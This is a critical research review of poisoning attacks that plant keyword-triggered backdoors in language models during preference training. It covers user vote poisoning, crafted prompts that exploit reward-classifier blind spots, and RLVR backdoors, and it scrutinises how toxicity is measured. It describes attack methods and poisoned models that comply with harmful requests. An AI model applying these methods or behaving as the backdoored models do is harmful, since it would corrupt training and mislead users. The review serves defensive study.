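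In all of these attacks, the attacker could edit a preference dataset or supply pairs for it. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, asked what an ordinary user could do with only a chat window and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The user can't write the model's replies, but can put two answers in the prompt, one false and one harmless, and ask the model to pick one at random. The user then gives the false answer a thumbs-up whenever the model picks it.

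The random choice matters because a vote changes the model little if the reply was already certain. If the false answer comes up about half the time, training can still raise its probability considerably. The attacker hopes the model will then give the false answer to people who simply ask the question.

Hilel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses single replies marked good or bad. Like DPO, KTO needs no separate reward model, so the votes trained the language model directly.

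The researchers first tried to teach the model about an invented animal called a "wag". The training data contained 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the attacker. Afterwards the model preferred the false answer in 51% of multiple-choice questions, or 65% when the attacker had also included the target question in the prompt. The paper gives the starting rate as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another, but the increase is large either way. When the attacker could write the replies directly, the rate reached 97%.

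Hilel and colleagues used false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, to test how many votes an attacker needed. They varied the attacker's votes from 10 to 1,000 and ran each combination 240 times. Adding 1,000 poisoned votes raised the rate of false answers from 26.75% to 85% when there were 2,000 ordinary ratings, and from 32% to 73% when there were 10,000. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60%.

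The ordinary ratings did little to dilute the attack, but they were not a demanding test of it, because they came from a dataset on which Zephyr had already been trained and were unrelated to the false stories. If real users asked about the S&P 500 and voted for correct answers, their votes would work against the attack, as honest pairs do when the trigger is a common word.

Hilel and colleagues also used votes to encourage code with a security flaw. The model came to prefer the flawed version in 53% of cases, up from at most 3%. They write that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to change the code a model writes, but this experiment used 2,000, or 40% of the training data.

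The multiple-choice format probably makes the attack look stronger than it is. It measures which of two given answers the model assigns a higher probability, whereas a real user asks an open question. A poster by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues for a 2026 version of the work reports results for both formats. For the invented animal, the false claim scored higher in 65% of multiple-choice questions but appeared in 11% of free answers. For the financial news, the figures were 86.7% and 8%.

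The abstract of the 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also occurs with DPO, so it does not depend on KTO. According to the poster, GPT-5 chose the planted answer 43% of the time when the attacker's prompt asked for a random choice. This suggests that a user could get a much stronger model to produce replies to vote on, but it doesn't show that the votes would change GPT-5, which the researchers could not train.

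A single person could cast several hundred votes, but a developer would have to select them for training, and random sampling would reduce their number, as it does with crafted prompts. An attacker who wanted abuse instead of false news would also have to get the model to write something abusive first, because users can vote only on what it has written. Hilel and colleagues did not test whether that would work.

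## Poisoned user prompts: exploiting the mistakes of an uncorrupted reward model

Chen and colleagues claimed in September 2024 that crafted prompts making up 1% of the data can make a model more toxic about a chosen keyword. Their attacker supplies only prompts and does not interfere with the training of the reward model. The rewards come from ready-made classifiers that other people had trained to recognise toxic or negative text. Chen and colleagues write in the abstract that the attack "subtly alters the reward feedback mechanism". More exactly, it changes which replies the classifier scores and leaves the classifier itself unchanged.

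### How a toxic reply can earn a high reward

In most of the experiments, the reward came from a hate-speech classifier that Meta had trained on 40,000 texts. Replies that the classifier scored as less toxic received higher rewards. All such classifiers make mistakes. For example, one that has mostly learned to spot slurs may rate a sneering remark without slurs as harmless.

The attacker looks for prompts that draw toxic replies the classifier rates as harmless. If a developer trains on these prompts, the policy writes the toxic replies, the classifier gives them high scores, and PPO makes them more likely. Every crafted prompt contains the keyword and few of the others do, so the policy may learn to write toxic replies whenever the keyword appears, even in prompts that look nothing like the crafted ones. Training on the ordinary prompts still discourages toxicity when the keyword is absent.

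A high score isn't always enough to reinforce a toxic reply, because PPO strengthens only replies that score better than expected. Suppose the policy answers a crafted prompt with a veiled insult half the time and politely the other half. If the classifier gives the insult 0.95 and the polite reply 0.85, the expected score is 0.90 and PPO makes the insult more likely. If the polite reply gets 0.99 instead, the expected score is 0.97 and PPO makes the insult less likely, though it still scores 0.95.

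Chen and colleagues looked for toxic replies with high scores, without requiring that they outscore polite replies to the same prompt. The attack can still work because PPO compares each reply's score with an expected score, which it estimates using a network that is also being trained. Early in training that estimate is rough, so a high-scoring toxic reply may exceed it, and PPO would then make such replies more likely.

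In the "SUDO" attack, the reward model learned to treat prompts with the trigger differently. In this attack, the classifier rates the replies and doesn't need to react to the keyword. A developer who tested the classifier with and without the keyword could find nothing wrong, because only the language model would have learned the association.

### Selected and generated prompts

The attacker in this scenario can't see the reward classifier or the inside of the language model, so has to practise on substitutes. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 to write replies, a classifier trained on tweets to predict the rewards, and another classifier to measure toxicity. When a reply was rated toxic but earned a high reward, the two classifiers disagreed, and in some cases the toxicity classifier may have been wrong.

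They found prompts in two ways. The selection method (SEL) searches existing text for them. GPT-2 answers many prompts, and the attacker keeps those whose replies are toxic and well rewarded when the keyword is present, but harmless when it is absent.

The generation method (GEN) starts from the reply instead. The attacker takes a sentence that is toxic but scores well, then builds a prompt around the keyword, using an automated search to adjust it until a language model is likely to reply with that sentence. Chen and colleagues report that their generated prompts made the stand-in model produce the intended sentence every time.

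They stress that their attacker never edits a reply, unlike attackers who poison demonstrations or preference pairs. That holds for both methods, but with GEN the attacker has in effect written the reply in advance and only needs the model to copy it. The users in Hilel and colleagues' experiments also put the reply they wanted in the prompt, but they had the model choose it at random so that training still had something to strengthen. A generated prompt that worked every time on the real target would leave training nothing to strengthen. A prompt built for GPT-2 will probably work less reliably on another model, which might help the attacker.

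Chen and colleagues also gave the crafted prompts directly to several language models, without any training, to see whether the effect carried over. Replies to GEN prompts scored high on both toxicity and reward. Replies to SEL prompts received similar rewards but were less toxic. SEL depends on how GPT-2 continued a piece of text, and a different model may continue it differently.

Just adding many prompts that mention the keyword doesn't have the same effect. In a test on a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the politician's name generally lowered the rewards for replies. Reinforcement learning discourages whatever makes replies score badly, so ordinary prompts with the keyword may make the model more careful about the politician. Chen and colleagues use the lower rewards to explain why randomly chosen prompts made a poor attack.

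### The results for LLaMA-2

The largest model in the study was LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a version of LLaMA-2 that Meta had already tuned with human feedback. Chen and colleagues trained it further with PPO on 4,000 prompts drawn from everyday dialogues and the least toxic part of a dataset of sentence openings. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker supplied about 40 of these prompts. The keyword was the name of the political figure.

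They also trained three GPT-Neo models, which the research group EleutherAI had built as open replications of GPT-3. The paper calls these models "GPT-3", but at 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, they are much smaller than OpenAI's model of that name.

Chen and colleagues picked 700 toxic comments at random from a collection of Wikipedia discussions and had each model reply to them with and without the keyword in the prompt. A classifier then gave each reply a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Because every test prompt was toxic, the results don't show how the model would answer a polite question about the politician.

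The table gives the mean scores for LLaMA-2. The last column is the trigger effect, the score with the keyword minus the score without it.

| Prompts | Poisoning rate | Without keyword | With keyword | Trigger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the extra training) | – | 0.079 | 0.074 | −0.005 |
| SEL | 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.029 |
| SEL | 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.013 |
| SEL | 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.048 |
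| SEL | 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| SEL | 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.068 |
| GEN | 1% | 0.078 | 0.254 | 0.176 |
| GEN | 5% | 0.131 | 0.179 | 0.048 |
| GEN | 10% | 0.134 | 0.184 | 0.050 |
| GEN | 20% | 0.129 | 0.232 | 0.103 |
| GEN | 50% | 0.139 | 0.217 | 0.078 |

The most striking result is for GEN at 1%, where the keyword raised mean toxicity from 0.078 to 0.254. Chen and colleagues report this as a 226.9% increase, which makes the score more than three times as high. Their abstract, however, describes toxicity as "up to two times higher", which could mean twice or three times as high, and neither matches the table exactly. With SEL at the same rate, the score rose only 26.5%, from 0.109 to 0.138.

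Adding more poisoned prompts did not steadily strengthen the attack. When the share of GEN prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the trigger effect fell from 0.176 to 0.048, and at 50% it was still less than half its 1% level. SEL was weakest at 5% and strongest at 20%. Chen and colleagues write that the SEL increases ranged from 26.5% to 157.4%, but their table includes an increase of only 7.6% at the 5% rate.

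An attack could work best with the least poison, but that result needs explaining, and one possible explanation is chance. The GEN run at 1% has both the lowest score without the keyword and the highest score with it, and the large percentage depends on both. In the other four GEN runs, the score without the keyword was between 0.129 and 0.139. Chen and colleagues give one figure for each setting, with no margin of error. Reinforcement learning results can vary between runs that differ only in their random choices, so it would take several repeats at 1% to tell a strong attack from a lucky run.

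The table also lacks a LLaMA-2 model that had the same extra training on clean prompts. It compares the poisoned model only with the model before that training, so the differences include any effect of the extra training itself, which might have changed how the model responded to the politician's name even without poisoned prompts. Chen and colleagues did train clean versions of the GPT-Neo models, and there the effect of the poison varied considerably with the model and the dataset.

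The missing control also makes the attack's stealth hard to judge. Chen and colleagues wanted the poisoned model to be less toxic than the original whenever the keyword was absent, so that the training would appear to have worked. In eight of the ten poisoned LLaMA-2 runs, toxicity without the keyword was higher than before training, by as much as 0.077. Without a clean run, we can't tell whether the poison affected replies to prompts without the keyword or the extra training made this model more toxic in general.

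### Other keywords, classifiers and training lengths

Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-Neo with "USA", "China" and "iPhone" as keywords. For each, they compared crafted prompts with randomly chosen prompts containing the same keyword. They don't report the model's size or the poisoning rate for this test.

| Keyword | Prompts | Without keyword | With keyword | Trigger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
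| USA | Random | 0.243 | 0.206 | −0.037 |
| USA | SEL | 0.195 | 0.229 | 0.034 |
| USA | GEN | 0.243 | 0.361 | 0.118 |
| China | Random | 0.254 | 0.229 | −0.025 |
| China | SEL | 0.222 | 0.302 | 0.080 |
| China | GEN | 0.262 | 0.324 | 0.062 |
| iPhone | Random | 0.155 | 0.156 | 0.001 |
| iPhone | SEL | 0.196 | 0.251 | 0.055 |
| iPhone | GEN | 0.141 | 0.267 | 0.126 |

With crafted prompts, the keyword raised toxicity in all six cases. With random prompts, it lowered toxicity for "USA" and "China" and barely changed it for "iPhone". This comparison is better evidence for the attack than the LLaMA-2 table, because the models given random prompts had also trained on the keyword, so exposure to the word alone can't explain the result. GEN had the larger effect for "USA" and "iPhone", and SEL for "China".

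In the crafted prompts, the keyword came at the start of the sentence. To check whether the model responded to the keyword only in that position, Chen and colleagues replaced names in the test prompts with the keyword, wherever they occurred. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model, toxicity was 0.29 after training on GEN prompts, 0.21 after SEL prompts, 0.18 after random prompts and 0.13 after clean training. The GEN effect clearly didn't depend on position, but the SEL result was only slightly higher than the one for random prompts.

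The smallest GPT-Neo model was also trained with two other classifiers in place of the hate-speech classifier. The first was trained on online comments to detect toxicity. With this reward, toxicity after the keyword was 0.191 for GEN, compared with 0.130 for random prompts. The second was a sentiment classifier, which rewards positive replies rather than harmless ones. With this reward, GEN raised toxicity from 0.151 to 0.175, and SEL lowered it slightly.

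These results only partly support Chen and colleagues' claim that the attack is universal. One of their two methods failed with one of the two alternative classifiers, and the other method's effect with that classifier was only 0.024. All the classifiers were also fairly small models built to sort texts into categories, not reward models trained on preference pairs like InstructGPT's.

The length of training also made a difference. PPO can go over each batch of replies several times before the policy generates new ones, and Chen and colleagues tried 20, 30 and 40 passes, which they call PPO epochs. The trigger effect stayed close to zero for the clean-trained model, between −0.030 and −0.003. It ranged from 0.045 to 0.117 for SEL and from 0.014 to 0.055 for GEN, so SEL, usually the weaker method, did better in this test.

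They conclude that there is a trade-off: more passes teach the intended behaviour better but also make a model easier to poison. That would make sense, because the algorithm learns more from every reply, including the toxic ones. But their account is inconsistent, because elsewhere in the same passage they say the difference in toxicity shrinks as the number of passes increases.

The size of the training set had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues tried 4,000, 12,000 and 20,000 prompts with the smallest GPT-Neo model and a poisoning rate of 10%. With 4,000 prompts, SEL changed toxicity by only −0.1%, although the attacker had supplied 400 prompts, ten times as many as in the best LLaMA-2 run. Both methods raised toxicity by 4.4% with 12,000 prompts, and GEN raised it by 2.6% with 20,000.

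Chen and colleagues also checked whether poisoned models still wrote fluently by measuring perplexity, or how predictable a text is to a language model. Lower perplexity usually indicates more natural writing. Chen and colleagues report that poisoned and clean models scored about the same, but the exact comparison is hard to make because they attribute the values 13.5 and 17.3 to the clean model in one paragraph and to the SEL model in the next.

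### Later experiments with poisoned prompts

No independent replication of these results appears to have been published. Chen and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 1 September 2024, and as of June 2026 its public record listed no later version and no journal or conference. Repeating the LLaMA-2 experiment with a clean-trained model and several runs per setting would answer the main open questions and, by 2026 standards, need little computing power.

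The backdoor chapter of the first author's later doctoral dissertation, *Security Enhancements for LLM-Based Chatbots* (Chen, 2025), describes a different attack. The attacker poisons the conversations used for fine-tuning and spreads the trigger, such as an interjection, over several turns. The poisoned share was below 2%. The attack involves no reward model, so its success doesn't show whether poisoning prompts alone can implant a backdoor. Chen acknowledges that the tests covered only smaller models and one small set of everyday conversations.

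*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) describes a more closely related attack, which poisons the prompts in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, the reward comes from an automatic checker that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works. The checker doesn't assess whether the rest of the reply is harmful, and the crafted prompts exploit this. Guo and colleagues did not alter the checker. They added 200 crafted problems to training sets of about 8,000 to 13,000, a poisoning rate of roughly 2%.

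They trained a poisoned and a clean version of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After training on mathematics, the poisoned Llama-3-8B produced harmful output in 75.7% of tests with the trigger, compared with 10.7% for the clean version. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, the figures were 64.3% and 11.2%. These effects are much larger and more consistent than those in the LLaMA-2 table.

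Guo and colleagues also used the clean versions to explain a drop in safety on prompts without the trigger. Llama-3-8B's safety score on these prompts fell from 27.6 before training to 22.1 after poisoned training. It fell almost as far, to 22.6, after clean training, so ordinary training accounted for nearly all of the decline. Chen and colleagues can't rule out the same explanation for the higher toxicity in their poisoned LLaMA-2 models.

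The 2026 experiments support the idea that prompts alone can plant a backdoor when the reward makes mistakes that the attacker can predict. They don't confirm that a politician's name can make a model abusive. The trigger was a secret pattern that ordinary users wouldn't type, and it made the model comply with harmful requests rather than write toxic replies. The attacker also contributed complete training problems with their correct answers, which takes more access than typing into a chat window.

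### Is a compromise "potentially inevitable"?

Chen and colleagues conclude from their results that if developers train on users' prompts, a hidden compromise is "not only feasible but potentially inevitable", whatever the reward model, the rewards or the language model. For that to be true, the attack would have to succeed at every step from the user's prompt to the finished model.

Enough of the crafted prompts must first get into the training data. Chen and colleagues assume they do, but random sampling from millions of conversations would dilute them heavily.

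The policy must then answer the crafted prompts with toxic text. Chen and colleagues concede that more capable models could be harder to attack, and that a model such as ChatGPT may refuse a large share of the prompts. An attacker would then need to collect far more candidates to find enough that work, which they describe as an obstacle to large-scale attacks. Failed prompts could even work against the attacker, because if the policy refuses politely and the reward model scores the refusal highly, reinforcement learning strengthens polite refusals in the presence of the keyword.

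The attack also works only if some toxic replies earn high rewards. This is the most secure part of the argument, because no reward model recognises every toxic text, as Chen and colleagues point out in discussing their method's limits. But an attacker has to find the mistakes without seeing the reward model, and those of a company's private model are much harder to guess than the predictable blind spot of a mathematics checker. The stand-in classifier worked in these experiments because it resembled the actual reward models, which were also small public models for detecting offensive text.

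A reward model trained on preferences might resist GEN in particular. GEN prompts are designed to make the policy repeat a sentence, and a classifier that checks only for toxicity doesn't penalize repetition. People who compare replies usually prefer one that answers the prompt, so a reward model trained on their choices would probably give a repeated sentence a low score, toxic or not. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Developers can also check highly rewarded replies with more than one model, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

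Even if all of this succeeds, the model still has to associate the keyword with toxicity when ordinary prompts also contain it. Suppose an attacker supplies 200 prompts about the iPhone in a training set of 20,000. If one in a hundred of the other prompts also mentions the iPhone, that adds about 198, so the attacker controls only about half of the prompts with the keyword. The tests with random prompts suggest that the ordinary half would leave toxicity unchanged or reduce it. None of the experiments varied the number of ordinary prompts with the keyword, although the attack is meant for common words.

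The attack would also have to work on any language model to be "inevitable." Chen and colleagues tested four, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and the results varied with the model, the method and the reward. These results show that the attack can work under some conditions, but not that a developer has no way to avoid it.

Finally, the compromise is supposed to stay hidden, but in most of the LLaMA-2 runs, a developer who compared the model's toxicity before and after training would have seen an increase even without knowing the trigger word.

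## What a toxicity score measures, and how to isolate the effect of a keyword

The evidence that crafted prompts can make a model abusive about a politician is a set of scores from a toxicity classifier. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 when the prompt includes the keyword, the attack may have worked, but the politician's name, the choice of test prompts or chance could also have raised the score.

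### How a classifier arrives at its number

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments, ask people whether each one is toxic, and train a model to predict their answers. The best-known example is Perspective, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Its training comments came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, according to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Conversation AI, the research initiative that created the models, says the score is based on how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic.

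Chen and colleagues judged their models' replies with a similar classifier, a version of the small language model BERT trained on Wikipedia comments from a public Jigsaw dataset.

Researchers disagree about whether a toxicity score between 0 and 1 is a probability. Gehman and colleagues read it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated Perspective, adjusting its scores to match how often texts with each score were toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw made this adjustment on a sample that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real collections of text.

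Suppose that in the balanced sample, four out of five comments with a score of 0.8 are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, we multiply those odds by 5/95 and get about 0.21 to 1, so a reply with the same score has only a 17% chance of being toxic.

The score measures how closely a comment resembles ones that people called toxic, not how severe it is, so a death threat and a mild insult can both score 0.9. People also differ in what they call toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues) surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

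Classifiers trained on human comments may also be less reliable on text written by a model. When Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgements, they found 88% agreement on 100 documents from the web but only 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. The correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

### Averages and tails

A mean score of 0.2 could come from a model whose replies are all slightly rude, or from one that writes something vicious a fifth of the time and is otherwise polite. Chen and colleagues generated one reply per prompt and reported only the means, so readers can't tell these cases apart. GPT-2 is more like the second model. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of its replies scored close to zero, while 4.2% scored above 0.5.

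Researchers use several measures to describe this tail of highly toxic replies. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 replies to each prompt, took the highest score for each prompt, and averaged those scores to get the expected maximum toxicity. They also calculated the toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 replies scored 0.5 or more. GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 88% on toxic ones. A simpler measure is the toxic fraction, the share of all replies that score above the threshold.

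*Aya Model* (2024) points out that both of Gehman and colleagues' measures rise with the number of replies per prompt. If each reply had an independent 4.2% chance of being toxic, the chance of getting at least one toxic reply would be 19% with five replies and 66% with 25. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) defines "toxicity probability" differently, as an average score expressed as a percentage.

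The toxic fraction suits a keyword test best, because a user normally sees one reply rather than the worst of 25. The other measures also leave little room for an increase when the test prompts are toxic. If a model already has a toxicity probability of 88%, a keyword can add at most 12 percentage points. But the toxic fraction depends on the threshold, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) warns that this choice can drastically change results. Reporting the mean and the toxic fraction at several thresholds would avoid relying on a single threshold.

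### Toxic language and harmful help

A model can help with a crime without using rude language. When asked for an identity card with false details, one of Rando and Tramèr's poisoned models cheerfully offered to make one. When asked for a US senator's home address, it replied, "Sure, here it is!" A toxicity classifier would probably score both replies low, and score a reply that refused the same requests with insults high.

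The reply about the senator didn't contain an address, so the model agreed to the request without fulfilling it. A test of harmful help therefore needs to check what the reply provides as well as whether the model agrees.

Preference labels are also only loosely related to toxicity. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used Perspective to score replies from Anthropic's preference data. The mean score was 0.13 for the preferred replies and 0.18 for the rejected ones, and 5.7% of the preferred replies scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. The gap is small partly because some of the labels concerned helpfulness.

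Li and colleagues then trained four models on this data and found almost no overall change in toxicity. But after training, the models agreed with stereotyped statements about groups of people more than 80% of the time, up from less than 40%. An unchanged toxicity score therefore doesn't show that a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

### How the score can rise without a backdoor

Some names raise a classifier's score by themselves. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took 1,000 online comments from each of four collections and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. In the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, while others lowered it by almost 0.02. The names of politicians and actors tended to score higher than those of musicians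 and athletes. Differences in single sentences could be much larger. For example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

Words for social groups can have the same effect. Hartmann and colleagues recall that the sentence "I am a gay man" was scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page about Perspective, traces such errors to training data in which most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic.

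A reply to a prompt about a politician will often repeat the politician's name, so it may get a higher toxicity score even if its tone is the same. An average shift of 0.03 is about as large as the whole trigger effect of 0.029 that Chen and colleagues' selection method (SEL) produced in LLaMA-2 at 1% poisoning. They used a different classifier and didn't report how the name affected its scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest reducing this bias by scoring each text with several names and averaging the results.

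Toxic test prompts can also raise a reply's toxicity score. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that models wrote more toxic continuations as the prompts became more toxic. A reply that merely quotes an insult from the prompt can also get a high score. All 700 of Chen and colleagues' test prompts were toxic comments, so copying alone could have made a reply look toxic.

This matters most for Chen and colleagues' generation method (GEN), which builds prompts that the model is likely to repeat. Training on these prompts could teach a model to copy whatever comes with the keyword. On toxic test prompts, copying would look like a toxicity backdoor, but given a polite question about the politician, the model would just repeat the question. Researchers could check for copying by testing neutral prompts or counting the words each reply shares with its prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report either check.

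The test comments also came from the Jigsaw dataset used to train the BERT classifier, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test comments separate from the training comments. If the classifier was trained on a comment labeled toxic, it would probably give a copy of that comment a high score.

Reply length may also affect the score. GLM-130B's developers scored only the first full sentence of each continuation, because Perspective's score seemed to increase with sentence length. A poisoned model that wrote longer replies after the keyword could therefore seem more toxic. Chen and colleagues limited replies to 100 tokens, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

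### Calculating the net trigger effect

A model trained on clean data can also have a trigger effect (mean toxicity with the keyword minus mean toxicity without it), because of ordinary associations with the name or the classifier's reaction to it. Subtracting that gives the

net trigger effect = trigger effect of the poisoned model − trigger effect of the clean-trained model

The two models must start from the same parameters and go through the same training, apart from the poison. If the name adds 0.03 to both models' scores, the subtraction removes it, but part of that bias remains if the poison makes the model repeat the name or the prompt more often.

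Chen and colleagues' results for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo show why the subtraction is necessary. The training prompts were everyday conversations from the DailyDialogue collection, and the keyword was the politician's name. The "random" prompts contained the name but weren't crafted.

| Added prompts | Without keyword | With keyword | Trigger effect | Net trigger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
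| None (clean training) | 0.220 | 0.164 | −0.056 | – |
| Random | 0.315 | 0.256 | −0.059 | −0.003 |
| SEL | 0.208 | 0.235 | 0.027 | 0.083 |
| GEN | 0.148 | 0.199 | 0.051 | 0.107 |

GEN has the largest net trigger effect, even though it has the lowest toxicity score with the keyword. Random prompts produce the highest score with the keyword, but their net trigger effect is practically zero. The model trained on them had become ruder in general and was even more toxic without the keyword. Chen and colleagues' table compares the scores with the keyword to the clean model's 0.164, which ranks the attacks in the same order as the scores alone.

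Most of GEN's net effect comes from lower toxicity without the keyword. Its score with the keyword was 0.035 higher than the clean model's, while its score without the keyword was 0.072 lower. The net trigger effect measures how much the poison widened the gap in toxicity between prompts with and without the keyword. It doesn't measure how much more abuse someone asking about the politician would receive, so a study should report the original scores as well.

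The clean model's scores can also distort the result. The 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on clean DailyDialogue prompts scored 0.166 without the keyword and 0.056 with it, a trigger effect of −0.110. That 0.056 is less than half the next-lowest score in the GPT-Neo table. The same model trained on clean prompts from Gehman and colleagues' dataset scored 0.200 with the keyword.

Subtracting −0.110 adds 0.110 to every result. SEL and GEN then have net effects of 0.193 and 0.195, but random prompts also have a net effect of 0.087. The effects of SEL and GEN fall to 0.106 and 0.108 when measured against the model trained on random prompts instead. A single odd clean run may therefore account for almost half of the apparent effect.

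The next table gives the same calculation for all three GPT-Neo models and both sets of training prompts.

| Model | Training prompts | Clean model's trigger effect | Random, net | SEL, net | GEN, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.000 | −0.032 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| 125M | DailyDialogue | 0.097 | −0.120 | −0.100 | 0.028 |
| 1.3B | RealToxicityPrompts | −0.002 | −0.076 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
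| 1.3B | DailyDialogue | −0.056 | −0.003 | 0.083 | 0.107 |
| 2.7B | RealToxicityPrompts | −0.017 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.159 |
| 2.7B | DailyDialogue | −0.110 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

Without poison, the trigger effect ranged from −0.110 to 0.097, so an effect of 0.05 in a single poisoned model means little. SEL and GEN each had a higher net effect than random prompts in all six rows, which is stronger evidence and doesn't depend on the clean model. If a method were no better than random prompts and the rows were independent, it would have only a 1 in 64 chance of coming out ahead in all six.

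Crafted prompts also did better than random ones in the tests with "USA", "China" and "iPhone", but SEL's lead was only 0.020 in one row and 0.008 in another, and copying could explain some of GEN's lead.

### Why percentage increases mislead

Chen and colleagues summarise their LLaMA-2 results as percentage increases in toxicity from prompts without the keyword to prompts with it. With SEL, toxicity with the keyword was nearly the same at 20% poisoning (0.203) as at 50% (0.204), but the reported increases were 157.4% and 50.4%. They differ because toxicity without the keyword was 0.079 at 20% poisoning and 0.136 at 50%.

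The trigger effects, 0.124 and 0.068, also differ because of those lower scores. But a percentage increase divides the trigger effect by the score without the keyword, so a low starting score inflates the percentage twice, by making the trigger effect larger and the divisor smaller. A rise from 0.002 to 0.010 would be a 400% increase, although hardly any user would notice it.

The paper also uses the percent sign in two ways. In the GPT-Neo table, an increase of "19.6%" means the score with the keyword was 0.196 higher than the clean model's (0.252 compared with 0.056). The same increase would be 350% if calculated like the LLaMA-2 percentages. Reporting differences on the original scale from 0 to 1 avoids both problems.

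### How many repeats a test needs

One source of error is the choice of prompts and replies. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.2 have a standard deviation of at most 0.4. If the errors are independent, the 95% margin of error for 700 replies is at most about 0.03 for a mean, 0.04 for a trigger effect and 0.06 for a net trigger effect. Sampling alone could therefore explain SEL's trigger effect of 0.029 in LLaMA-2, but the net effects of 0.083 and 0.107 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model are too large for that.

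The actual margins are probably smaller, because most sets of scores vary less than this and using the same prompts in both conditions usually cancels some of the variation. Researchers can estimate the margins by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the test results with replacement and recalculating the effect. Gehman and colleagues did this 1,000 times to estimate expected maximum toxicity for text written without a prompt. In a keyword test, each draw should keep together a prompt's replies with and without the keyword.

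Chen and colleagues' table gives two pairs of scores for the 125-million-parameter model before training, one listed under each set of training prompts. The model had not yet been trained on either set, so the second pair may be an accidental repeat of the same test. The score without the keyword is 0.265 in one pair and 0.223 in the other, and the score with it is 0.197 and 0.144. The trigger effects, −0.068 and −0.079, are much closer together. If the pairs come from repeated tests, the trigger effect was more stable than the scores.

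Training runs differ by chance, and adding test prompts doesn't show by how much. Each run counts as one observation, however many of its replies researchers score, so they need to train both the clean and the poisoned version several times.

The trigger effects of the six clean GPT-Neo models have a standard deviation of about 0.07, which gives a rough idea of how many runs might be necessary. If repeated runs varied that much, five clean and five poisoned runs would estimate the net trigger effect with a 95% margin of error of about 0.10, and ten of each would reduce the margin to about 0.065. The six models differed in size and training data, so repeats of a single setting might vary less, but one run per setting still can't establish an effect of 0.1.

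### The end of Perspective and the choice of a judge

Perspective will be unavailable for new experiments after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw planned to take new access requests only until February 2026, and it won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. To preserve a record, they released its scores for 5.9 million texts.

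Comparing scores over time was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without always announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to rescore the prompts in Gehman and colleagues' dataset. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was the same. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity for one recently published method of reducing toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. That change is about as large as the net trigger effects in the GPT-Neo experiments. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old text before comparing it with new text and to record the date of scoring.

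A classifier that researchers can download and keep doesn't change in this way. *Whispering Experts* (2024) used one instead of Perspective for this reason, and Chen and colleagues' BERT classifier has the same advantage. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, the most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it.

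Language models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can also judge replies, using a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. Researchers can then ask directly whether a reply abuses the politician or only quotes abuse from the prompt. However, changing the policy can change the score, so Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to publish the instructions and settings of any language model they use as a judge. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable parameters, reported alongside human labels.

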